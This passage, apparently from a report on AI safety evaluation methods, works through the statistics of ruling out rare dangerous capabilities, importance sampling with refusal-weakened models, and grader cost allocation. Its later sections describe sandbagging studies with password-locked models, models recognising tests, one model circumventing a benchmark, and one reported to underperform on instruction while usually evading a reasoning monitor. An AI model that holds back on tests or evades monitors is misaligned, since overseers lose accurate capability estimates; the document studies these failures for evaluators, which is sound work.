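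The budget matters even more. Running 100,000 trials would cost about $2,300 for multiple-choice questions at the price assumed earlier, but $23 million for runs of The Last Ones at $230 each. With $1 million, an evaluator could pay for about 4,300 of those runs, and if all of them failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about one in 1,450. The same money would buy about 3,300 laboratory protocols graded by specialists at $300 each, for a bound of one in 1,100. It would also buy over 40 million multiple-choice questions, but nobody could write that many independent ones, so the evaluator would run out of good questions before running out of money.

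Kaur doesn't conclude that benchmarks are worthless. If a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, is long enough to divide the odds by 10, and seven of the eight test suites that Kaur examined have at least the 299 items needed to meet the 5% criterion. At a rate of 0.1%, the suites are too short. A model with that rate would give no harmful responses to 520 prompts 59% of the time, and none to 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest suite, 12% of the time.

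The rate at which a dangerous model gives harmful responses also determines how much evidence a clean record provides compared with a single harmful response. At 0.01%, one harmful response in 520 prompts is evidence of danger, and it is about 26 times as strong as the evidence of safety from a clean record. At 1%, one harmful response is weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous model would have produced about five. Evaluators can therefore learn a lot about common failures from a modest prompt list, but almost nothing about rare ones until they find one.

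Evaluators can get around the boundary by counting a more frequent event. Kaur points out that a grader who also counts borderline responses raises the measured rate, so fewer trials are enough. On The Last Ones, for example, evaluators could count runs that reach step 20 instead of complete takeovers. They would then need a reason to believe that a model that rarely reaches step 20 almost never reaches step 32. Evaluators can also get around the boundary by making each trial more sensitive, as a skilled red-team campaign does.

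### How rare a success an attacker can use

The boundary is a problem only if such rare successes are dangerous. An attacker who pays c per attempt and succeeds with probability p spends c/p on average to get one success. An evaluator who pays the same price needs about 3/p trials, all failures, to rule out that success rate with 95% confidence, and so spends about 3c/p. The evaluator must therefore spend about three times a given sum to show that a success would cost attackers at least that sum on average.

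If a model completed The Last Ones once in 10,000 runs, each takeover would cost an attacker $2.3 million on average. Most attackers with that much money could hire human hackers instead, and thousands of failed attempts on a real network would risk alerting its defenders, so evaluators have little reason to spend the $6.9 million needed to rule out such a rate. Ruling out a rate of 1% costs about $68,800, but a takeover could then still cost just over $23,000, which a criminal group could easily pay. Showing that a takeover would cost at least $1 million would take about $3 million, roughly what it cost to create LAB-Bench. That is expensive for one check on one model, but possible for a large developer.

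Rare successes matter more when many people try. A thousand attackers making ten attempts each make 10,000 in total, though none spends more than $2,300. Rare successes also matter more for text, which costs far less to generate than a network attack. A user could generate 10,000 laboratory protocols for about $2,300, but would then have to pick out the one that works. The need to grade protocols adds to evaluators' costs, but it also protects the public because a novice usually can't do it.

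However, this reasoning assumes that p is the same for every attempt. Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's rate from 5% to 71% with one change of method, and an attacker who made a similar discovery would no longer need thousands of attempts. The conceptual argument is therefore the more serious of the two for ability. An evaluator with $3 million might do better to spend $100,000 on each of thirty ways of eliciting the capability than to repeat a single one 13,000 times.

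### Finding rare successes with fewer trials

Kaur says the boundary would move if someone found a way to draw out rare behaviour at a cost that grows more slowly than 1/p. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, may be one such way. The experimenter makes the rare event common, counts how often it occurs, and then adjusts the count to correct for the increased frequency.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on very small language models, with one to four layers. They picked single tokens that the models had between a one-in-a-billion and a one-in-100,000 chance of producing on a random input. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, so few that ordinary sampling would almost never find an example. Their importance-sampling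 methods, which searched for inputs likely to produce the chosen token and reweighted the results, gave clearly better estimates than ordinary sampling could.

The method has to find some inputs that trigger the behaviour. If only a secret password would trigger it, the search would probably fail and the estimate would be zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity, which doesn't require an example of the behaviour. This was less accurate in their tests, but it might work where a search can't.

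Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, extended importance sampling from single tokens to whole responses. They keep the question fixed and estimate how often a model would answer it harmfully. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find the direction associated with refusing, and weaken it. The altered model refuses less often.
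2. They keep the altered model close to the original, either by mixing the two models' probabilities for each token or by letting the original take over after the first few tokens. An automatic search chooses the settings that should give the most precise estimates.
3. The altered model writes several hundred responses to the question, and another model judges whether each is harmful.
4. They weight each harmful response x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the original model would write it and q(x) the probability that the altered model would. They count harmless responses as zero and take the average over all responses.

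The weights correct for the alteration because a response that the altered model writes 2,000 times as often counts for only 1/2,000 as much. Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and the altered model gives one 20% of the time, with every harmful response 2,000 times as likely as before. Of 500 responses from the altered model, about 100 are harmful. Each has a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimate is 100/(500 × 2,000), or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 responses from the original model would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

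Angell and colleagues tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals). They report that their method matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses and can estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 responses. It also worked for two other behaviours, flattering the user and making up facts.

The saving is less certain than it sounds, because Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against only 10,000 ordinary responses per request. If the true rate were one in 10,000, that sample would contain one harmful response on average. Finding exactly one gives a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000, so the comparison is very imprecise at the lowest rates. The sample would also contain no harmful responses 37% of the time, and they left requests with none out of the comparison. The method's accuracy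 is better established for rates around one in 1,000 than for one in 10,000. For one request they estimate a rate of five in a trillion, which is too low to check by ordinary sampling.

Some of their other results support the pessimists. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it responded harmfully at least once to 74%. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%. Testing each request once missed most of the requests that eventually drew a harmful response from these models.

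Wording also mattered greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated rate of harmful answers was zero with the original wording and 14% with the worst rephrasing. Even a very precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another. Testing many wordings is more informative, and Angell and colleagues could use 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the highest rates among the other 70%. But they drew both groups from the same collection, and an attacker would look for wordings outside it.

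### How far this moves the boundary

If the 10- to 20-fold saving held at lower rates, it would move Kaur's boundary from 1.4 in 100,000 to about one in a million. That would help a developer who wants to know how often its model writes harmful text in ordinary use, but it would help much less in showing that the model lacks an ability.

Angell and colleagues need the model's weights to alter its internal activity, and outside evaluators of commercial models often don't have them. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach that works without the weights. It treats the number of responses a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one like a patient's survival time in a medical study. The evaluator stops sampling many prompts before anything unsafe appears, just as a medical study ends before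 some patients have had the event it tracks.

Davidov and colleagues train a statistical model to predict this waiting time, then correct its predictions using a separate set of prompts. This gives a lower bound for each new prompt, for example that the first 200 responses will be safe. The bounds should be correct for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. The evaluator has to fix the number of responses for each prompt before sampling it, and can save money by collecting many responses for only some prompts. Each of those prompts then also represents prompts that were sampled less.

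This saving weakens the guarantee. Suppose the evaluator has 10,000 prompts for the correction and wants the guarantee to hold with 95% confidence. Under the formula that Davidov and colleagues prove, the promised 90% falls to about 85% if the evaluator samples every prompt for long enough, and to about 65% if the evaluator samples only one prompt in ten for that long. The guarantee also applies only to new prompts of the same kind as the old ones, and it allows some of the bounds to be wrong, so an attacker can choose prompts whose bounds are wrong.

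More fundamentally, these methods measure what a model tends to write more than what it can do. Weakening refusal reveals answers that the model could already give. Evaluators who want to test ability can use the less restricted model and count its successes directly, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra on predicting how biological sequences behave. They don't need to convert the result back into a rate for the original model, because an attacker may remove the refusals too. If the less restricted model still fails, this kind of importance sampling has no successes to make more common.

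To estimate a rare ability, evaluators would need an altered model that succeeds at the task more often, perhaps after training on similar attacks. They would then have to weight each run by how likely the original model is to produce it compared with the altered one. Suppose the altered model is on average 0.1% more likely than the original to write each token it chooses. It would then be about 22,000 times more likely to produce a run of 10,000 tokens, and for a million tokens the ratio would have more than 430 digits. Small differences between runs would therefore change their weights enormously, and one or two runs would determine the estimate. When testing for refusals, evaluators can avoid this by letting the original model take over early, since a model often shows in its first few words whether it will comply. This probably wouldn't help with a network attack that depends on thousands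 of later decisions. Angell and colleagues give formulas for longer conversations, but tested only single answers from models that do not reason step by step first.

Finally, every estimate depends on the judge that grades the responses, as Littlewood and Strigini warned about oracles. If the judge wrongly marks one harmless response in 1,000 as harmful, a model whose true rate is one in 10,000 will appear to have a rate of about 11 in 10,000, however many responses the evaluator collects. Importance sampling doesn't correct this, because it estimates how often the judge marks responses as harmful, including by mistake. In a small sample, even one mistake can spoil the estimate. A harmless response that both models are equally likely to write has a weight of 1, so misjudging one such response among 500 adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, which is 20 times the true rate.

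Missed harms are harder to notice than false alarms. A judge that misses half of all harmful responses only halves the estimate, but one that never flags a certain kind of harm will give a rate of zero for it. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judges make mistakes, but do not report how often. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether an estimate of one in 10,000 reflects the model's behaviour or the judge's errors.

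## Does a model that fails cheap checks also fail the costly ones?

Models that do badly on cheap tests usually do badly on expensive ones too, because both draw on many of the same abilities. The first three views differ over models that fail the cheap tests but pass the expensive ones. Evaluators who run cheap tests first rely on capable models rarely failing them. Those who choose the tests that give the most evidence for their cost rely on failures being independent, since otherwise they can't add up the bits of evidence from each test. Those who start with hard tests expect cheap ones to mislead, but the hard tests help only if they avoid whatever made the cheap ones misleading.

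### How well cheap scores predict expensive ones

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the results of four expensive benchmarks, in which AI agents do software work or research answers, from 19 sets of short questions. For each benchmark, they chose about 100 questions whose scores best tracked the benchmark results of models already tested, and fitted a formula linking the two. They tested this method by leaving out each of 14 models in turn and predicting its result. The predictions were off by less than 4 percentage points on average and ranked about 85% of model pairs correctly, for under 1% of the cost of running the benchmarks. By their figures, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark of 500 software problems costs about $600, while 16 of the 19 question sets cost less than two cents a question.

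An average error of 4 points is small enough for choosing between models, but too large for showing that a model lacks a capability. The error is nearly as large as the success rates an evaluator wants to rule out, so a prediction of 0% can't show that a model succeeds less than 5% of the time. The formula also assumes that a new model combines its skills as the old ones did, which may not hold if its developer trains it heavily on network attacks or avoids such training. Finally, Song and colleagues studied ordinary tasks, which give a model little reason to refuse or hold back.

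For dangerous tasks, evaluators often can't check the prediction. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests first testing a harmless substitute on similar tasks. The substitute would have to explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on new tasks (an R² above 0.25) before anyone applied its findings to the dangerous task. That is a low bar, since it corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 and leaves up to three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Applying the findings to the dangerous task would also still require judgement, which can overestimate the benefit of AI. The novice laboratory trial, for example, did not find the large benefit that question sets had suggested.

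### Why a capable model might fail

A capable model can fail a cheap check for at least six reasons. Some would spoil an expensive check as well.

| Reason for the failure | Would the expensive check fail too? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Yes, if it uses the same prompts and software | Different methods, fine-tuning |
| Too little time or too few tools | Only if its limits are also too tight | A larger budget |
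| The check demands a skill that the harm doesn't | Not if it resembles the real task | A better choice of task |
| Refusal | Yes, if it uses the same safety-trained model | A version trained not to refuse |
| Deliberate underperformance | Yes, if the model recognises it as a test | Training on correct solutions |
| A fault in the test | Not unless it contains the same fault | Checking that a solution exists |

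The third reason is that a model can fail a frightening task that an attack doesn't require. This is easy to overlook because such a task can seem like a good test. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk on new evaluations at Anthropic, Duvenaud (2024) gave the example of a model that guesses someone's password just by looking at them. Success would be alarming, but failure wouldn't show that the model is safe, since attackers have other ways in. He also asked whether evaluators were measuring the hard part of an attack, which might be patience or avoiding suspicion.

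Faulty tests are a particular problem when AI agents have to work with many files and programs. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 tasks that no agent had passed honestly. Every model can fail a task like this because the instructions are unclear or the scoring program is wrong. Repeated failures on such a faulty task would provide no evidence about what the model can do.

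Failures caused by too little time are easier to diagnose. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) examines completed runs by security agents to work out which would still have succeeded with a smaller budget. On Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag challenges, success rose with spending, though much more for some models than for others. On a defensive test in which agents search security logs, they often spent extra money on more searches after they had already missed the key piece of information. An evaluator can therefore check whether success is still rising at the largest budget tested. If it is, the failures are weak evidence of what the model could do with more.

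### What a shared cause does to the evidence

In the two-check example, a trial of check A costs 1 unit and has a sensitivity of 0.05. Ninety failures reduce the odds that the model has the capability 100-fold, provided that they are independent. Now suppose that in one case in ten, a capable model fails every trial of A for the same reason, perhaps because it refuses all such questions. This is a common-cause miss. In the other nine cases, the model succeeds on 5% of trials as before. The chance that a capable model produces 90 failures is then

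0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95^90 = 0.109.

The 90 failures therefore reduce the odds only about 9-fold. The first 45 reduce them 5.3-fold, and the second 45, which cost as much, reduce them by a further factor of only 1.7. The reduction can never exceed 10-fold for any method that fails outright on one capable model in ten.

Adding check B, which costs 30 units a trial and has a sensitivity of 0.9, helps only if the same problem doesn't affect it. If the problem affects A alone, two failures on B after the 90 on A bring the total reduction to about 920-fold. If it affects B as well, the total is still just under 10-fold, and the evaluator has spent 60 units for almost no further reduction.

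Using both checks can also be cheaper than repeating one. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that B would miss a capable model on every trial, for a reason unrelated to why A might miss it. Forty-five trials of A and one of B then cost 75 units and reduce the odds that the model is capable 28-fold, while spending 90 units on A alone reduces them 9-fold. The value of another trial depends on which checks the model has already failed, so the evidence-per-cost ranking has to account for those results.

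Similar prompts cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose the 90 trials of A come from nine templates with ten variants each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The divisor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, known as the design effect, is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 90 trials therefore count as about 47 independent ones, which reduce the odds 11-fold. Kaur prefers a fuller calculation, the beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary between templates. Here it reduces the odds 25-fold.

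The evaluator can solve this problem by spending more on new templates. With ten variants per template, as before, a 100-fold reduction takes about 130 trials by the fuller calculation and 171 by the simpler one. To fix a common-cause miss, however, the evaluator has to find and remove the cause. Cutting the chance of such a miss from 10% to 5% raises the limit on the reduction from 10-fold to 20-fold.

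### Gains from fine-tuning

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested how much an attacker could improve it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars. The researchers trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. They then gave one version a web browser and trained it on biology problems, and trained another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

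The largest gain came on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score didn't show that it lacked the capability. The trained version beat the experts' score of about 20%. However, the model stayed below the expert baseline at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

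In cybersecurity, training raised the score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and three other ways of eliciting the ability added at most four percentage points. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks and browsing rarely helped, so the changes that produced most of the biology gains could do little here. The model's problems were that it managed its time badly, struggled with tools and gave up too early. It failed both the cheap and the expensive checks because it lacked the ability. Wallace and colleagues therefore treat poor results on these tests as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks on its own.

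The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, even after fine-tuning. That conclusion depends on the methods OpenAI tried. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolding and acknowledge that better scaffolding might have improved the model's results, as Project Naptime's did for GPT-4 Turbo. Their results also cover only models available in August 2025. Some models have since completed simulated attacks of 32 steps, so it is no longer true that all models fail at long tasks.

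The biology result suggests that evaluators should deal with refusals before running any check. A developer can train one version of the model not to refuse and use it for every test, so the cost of removing refusals doesn't grow with the number of trials. Without that step, refusals can make a dangerous model look safe on both a cheap test and an expensive one.

### Abilities that a model hides

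Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could find abilities that someone had deliberately hidden. A red team from the UK AISI prepared five models. It trained two to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three models were harmless, though some had odd behaviors meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests.

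The blue team first had 160 hours but was not allowed to train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly. It wrongly flagged all three harmless models as hiding an ability and missed one of the two that were. Random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average. Changing the prompts was particularly misleading because it raised some harmless models' scores more than those of a model with a hidden ability. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team got two of the five right.

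Training was much better at recovering an ability than at showing that a model had hidden it. For each test, the blue team trained the model on a single correct solution written by a stronger model. This restored one model's full performance, and it also worked on the other when the researchers tried it after the game. But it raised some harmless models' scores by about 10 percentage points too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming.

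A developer who wants to show inability can often accept that ambiguity. If an attacker could fine-tune the model, an ability that appears after one example counts as dangerous whether the model was hiding it or learned it. The score after training may overstate what ordinary users can get, but that error is a cautious one. The method can also teach a model to pass the test without the broader ability. On noughts and crosses against a predictable opponent, most models reached nearly 100% after seeing one winning game, because they could repeat the moves.

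The same method is harder to apply to expensive checks, because even one correct solution to a network attack task has to come from an expert or a model that can already carry out the attack, whereas a correct quiz answer is easy to obtain. The blue team ran out of time to set up training for tasks that involved tools, so it found no evidence against the model that was hiding its hacking ability. Training on one test also didn't reliably recover an ability hidden only on another. An evaluator who has restored a model's performance on a cheap quiz therefore can't assume that the model will do its best on a cyber range.

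These cases were artificial, because the researchers deliberately trained the models to hide abilities. Both models also started from the same Llama model. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be easier to elicit hidden abilities from such models than from one that underperforms without being deliberately trained to.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

If a model can tell tests from real use, it can hold back only on tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Depending on the model, the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one was 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

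Models may recognize expensive tests as tests, too. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which the best figure for recognizing tests was 83% across all records but 95% for records of models acting as agents. If current models show the same pattern, moving from a quiz to a simulated network could make the test more obvious. Realistic detail might make it less obvious, but an evaluator would have to measure whether it does.

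These figures measure what models can recognise when asked. They don't measure whether models notice unprompted or whether noticing changes what they do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's conduct because the model seemed to recognise the test.

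Evidence is mixed on whether thinking about being tested changes how models behave. Among the results collected in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing such thoughts changed how often models acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. Neither result settles whether models would hide a dangerous ability, because misbehaving less when watched is different from pretending to be less capable. These experiments are also incomplete because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

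A model can also score higher because it recognizes a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and used its research skill to get around the test. In a test meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, this would produce a false positive, making the model seem to have a capability it lacks, so it wouldn't cause a dangerous model to be cleared.

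Suppose a capable model holds back whenever it recognises a test, and has an independent 90% chance of recognising each trial of check A. The check's sensitivity then falls from 0.05 to 0.005 per trial, so 90 failures reduce the odds that the model has the capability only 1.6-fold, and a 100-fold reduction takes 919 failures. The extra trials help because the model doesn't recognise all of them, so they would add nothing if it recognised every trial or decided once to hold back throughout. No one has published a measurement of how likely a current model is to behave in either way, so an evaluator has to assume a figure or use training that makes it matter less.

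### Redwood Research's account of when elicitation works

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains what an evaluator must establish before treating a test score as an upper limit. The evaluator defines the harm, builds a substitute task, gets the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates to the real setting. Each step can fail, but the paper focuses on getting the best performance.

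It separates misuse by people from dangers that come from the model itself. For misuse, the testers stand in for the attackers and have to be at least as capable. A hundred full-time contractors would probably have more labour and skill than the lone terrorists they represent, though not more than the whole community of open-source developers. The developer also has to repeat the comparison as public methods improve. If the model might hold back, even skilled testers may not see the behaviour that real use would bring out.

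One way Redwood considers of dealing with a model that underperforms is to prompt a version trained to be helpful without refusing. This works for habits that show up across many tasks, such as reluctance to discuss anything harmful, because they will come up during training and be removed. It may not work for a model that underperforms only on the few tests that matter most. The developer then has to argue that such targeted underperformance is unlikely.

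The other way is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. For this to work, the model has to underperform on the training examples as well as on the test, and the training has to penalise the underperformance enough to stop it. Redwood gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split evenly between training and testing. If the model underperforms only on collusion with other models, and collusion is among the five test tasks, the training never penalises the underperformance. Training can also fall short when humans can't demonstrate or recognise the model's best work, or when it is too expensive to produce enough good examples.

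Some of the account's reassurance is out of date. It describes models as barely able to reason about holding back and not yet able to hold back selectively, and it concludes that prompting a helpful version would be enough if a developer could justify believing this. But GPT-6 Astra underperformed when instructed to and usually evaded the monitor reading its reasoning, so developers can no longer assume that current models can't hold back.

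Redwood also suggested that an odd pattern of strengths and weaknesses would reveal that a model was underperforming. One of the models in Taylor and colleagues' game, which a red team had trained to avoid detection, showed no such pattern. The game's training results fit Redwood's account better. Training on a single example from the test in question was enough to expose underperformance, while training on other tasks could miss underperformance confined to that test.

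A model that selectively underperforms might pass a cheap, harmless-looking quiz and then fail the expensive test because that test looks dangerous. The expensive test, rather than the cheap one, would then clear the model by mistake. An evaluator who sees strong results on all the component skills but an unexpected failure on the full task has reason to investigate before treating the failure as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

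### What a positive control can measure

Evaluators measure a check's sensitivity on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. The control should have the same time, tools and grading as the model under test. If it never succeeds, the check is probably faulty or the elicitation poor, and evaluators should not count other models' failures as evidence that they lack the capability.

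The measured sensitivity may be too high for the model under test if, as Kaur warns, that model recognises the test and holds back. Suppose B catches the control 90% of the time, but the new model has a 10% chance of holding back every time. One failure then reduces the odds that it has the capability 5.3-fold instead of 10-fold, and two failures reduce them 9.2-fold instead of 100-fold. Running the control more often would not reveal the difference.

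The way evaluators choose controls can also inflate the figure. Mythos Preview is a natural control for The Last Ones partly because it finished that range. A model that could attack real networks but failed the range would be less likely to serve as a control, so the sample over-represents models that the check can catch. Choosing controls on separate evidence, such as experts' assessments of their attacks on other systems, would be better. Using a control far above the danger threshold can also inflate the figure, because a model that is only just dangerous will succeed on the check less often.

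To estimate how often a check misses capable models, evaluators need many different capable models as controls. A thousand trials on one model give a precise success rate for that model, but they count as only one case here. If 29 separately developed capable models all succeed at least once, the zero-success formula, applied to misses, gives 95% confidence that the check misses fewer than 10% of such models. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes 299 models. In Taylor and colleagues' final game, training recovered the hidden ability in both of the relevant models, but a method that fails on up to 78% of models could plausibly produce the same result.

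Those numbers are hard to reach because few models have the most dangerous abilities. Developers can create more controls by fine-tuning copies of one model, but the copies may all respond to a check in the same way. Redwood raises this objection to stress tests with deliberately weakened models, and recommends including several kinds of underperformance. If training removes all of them, and there is a good explanation of why it should, training is more likely to remove a new kind too.

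The required confidence can be very high. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined a small part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each component needed about 99.3% confidence, assuming the components were independent. If one component were the claim that elicitation had not missed the capability, controls alone would have to show a miss rate below 0.7%, which would take more than 400 capable models.

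Barrett and colleagues suggest that using several different arguments for the same claim could make the target easier to reach. Two lines of evidence that are each 92% reliable would together be more than 99.3% reliable if their failures were independent. A quiz and a cyber range that use the same model and prompts would not be independent in this way. A test of a fine-tuned version and an expert's attempt with different software would come closer to independence, even if each included fewer trials.

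## Which outputs to send to an expensive grader

Evaluators with a small budget can run more trials if a cheaper grader first picks out the outputs worth a specialist's attention. At the rates assumed earlier, a model writes a laboratory protocol for about 23 cents, and having a specialist grade it costs $300. The saving depends on whether grading or generation accounts for most of the cost, and on how often the cheaper grader misses a success.

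### Active testing

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to estimate a model's average error from a small number of expensive labels. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the correct label for every item in a large pool. The evaluator then picks items to label at random, with a higher chance of picking those that the tested model is more likely to have got wrong, according to the surrogate's predictions.

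On its own, this would make the model look worse than it is, because the evaluator picks too many hard items. Weights remove the bias, as in importance sampling, by counting an item for less the likelier it was to be picked. They also allow for the pool shrinking as the evaluator labels items. With N items in the pool and a budget of M labels, the m-th item picked has the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

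where q is the probability with which the evaluator picked it. If all the remaining items were equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1.

Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection for the same precision on simpler image-recognition tasks, and about half as many on a harder task with 100 kinds of object. The choice of surrogate mattered a lot. When they used the tested model's own uncertainty to pick items, the estimate on one task was worse than with random selection, probably because the model judged its uncertainty badly. A simple surrogate of a different type worked better on that task because its mistakes differed from the tested model's.

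In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation the method needs, making it practical for language models. Their surrogate uses a few labelled examples in its prompt, needs no further training, and can be a tenth of the size of the model under test. Across four text-classification datasets, the median reduction in squared error was 32% compared with random selection. They also found that the surrogate could be used to choose items without any answers from the tested model, which then had to answer only the chosen items, saving generation as well as grading. The original method needs the tested model's output on the whole pool, which would be unaffordable if each output were a network attack costing $230.

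Active testing failed in one case, when a large surrogate chose items for testing a large model on a dataset of film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels in the dataset. Of the 45 items on which the tested model seemed most wrong, 75% had incorrect labels. Removing those items reduced the problem, and removing the worst 136 solved it. Specialists who grade difficult outputs also make mistakes, which could spoil an estimate in the same way. Active testing also brought no gain in the hardest setting on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

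These studies used tasks with a fixed set of labels. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried to extend the method to models that write out their answers, and found that the weighted version no longer beat random selection. One reason is that a surrogate can phrase the same answer in many ways and so appear uncertain when it isn't. Another is that the surrogate is sometimes confident about an item on which the tested model struggles. Such an item is rarely selected, but when it is, it gets a huge weight and can dominate the estimate.

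Liu and colleagues' alternative is to group the questions instead of weighting each one. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the evaluator sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers vary in meaning. The evaluator assigns more labels to larger or more variable groups and samples at random within each. This saved 15% to 28% of the labels on four benchmarks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 chosen at random. They tested only questions whose answers a program could extract and compare with a key, so it is unclear whether the saving carries over to laboratory protocols.

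*Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) turned medical and scientific multiple-choice questions into statements that a model marks true or false. The statements were usually built from the model's second most likely answer. The best selection rule reduced estimation error by about 40% compared with random selection. Selecting by the model's raw uncertainty nearly doubled the error.

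All these methods estimate an average. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that finding rare failures that a first round of testing missed is a different problem, and that the budget should be divided differently for it.

### Combining a weak grader with a strong one

Active testing uses easily computed predictions to decide which outputs to label. Prediction-powered inference uses such predictions in the estimate itself. The evaluator averages a weak grader's scores over all outputs, then corrects that average using the outputs that a strong grader has also scored. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues) combines the two methods and reports more precise estimates than active testing alone, though on tasks that involve predicting numbers.

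*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out how many outputs to send to the specialist when the specialist and the weak grader differ in price. Let Y be the specialist's verdict on an output, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let W be the weak grader's score, between 0 and 1. Weak grading costs r_w and specialist grading costs r_s. The paper counts only these two costs, but generating each output also costs g, so the version here includes it.

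Under the simpler of their two policies, the evaluator sends each output to the specialist with the same probability p. An output that stays with the weak grader contributes W to the average, and one that goes to the specialist contributes

W + (Y − W)/p.

Dividing by p makes each correction stand for the outputs that the specialist didn't see. If p is 0.1, each correction counts ten times. The resulting average is unbiased however poor the weak grader is, but a poor grader makes it less precise. For T outputs, the expected squared error is

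(V − D + D/p)/T,

where V is the variance of the specialist's verdicts and D is the average squared difference between W and Y. The total cost is T(g + r_w + p·r_s). For a fixed budget, the best p therefore minimises

(g + r_w + p·r_s)(V − D + D/p).

When multiplied out, this has only two terms that depend on p. One is p·r_s(V − D), which grows with p, and the other is (g + r_w)D/p, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the fixed-rate rule:

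p = √{(g + r_w)D / [r_s(V − D)]}.

If this exceeds 1, or if D is at least as large as V, the specialist should grade everything.

For a capability that a model shows half the time, V is 0.25. Suppose a yes-or-no weak grader is wrong on 10% of outputs, so D is 0.1. Suppose also that generating an output costs 1, weak grading 0.1 and specialist grading 50. The rule then sends 12% of outputs to the specialist, and an equally precise estimate costs 45% less than if the specialist graded every output. If generation cost 50 and specialist grading 1, p would exceed 1, meaning that the specialist should grade every output because grading costs so little compared with generation.

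The other policy lets the probability depend on the output. Let u be the expected squared difference between W and Y for a given kind of output, and π the probability of sending that kind to the specialist. For a fixed number of specialist grades, the evaluator wants to minimize the average of u/π. Shifting a little probability from one kind of output to another can reduce that average unless u/π² is the same for both, so the best π is proportional to √u. If the weak grader's expected squared error is four times as large on one kind of output as on another, the first kind should be twice as likely to go to the specialist. The formula may give a probability above 1 for the outputs with the largest u. The evaluator sends all of those to the specialist and recalculates π for the rest.

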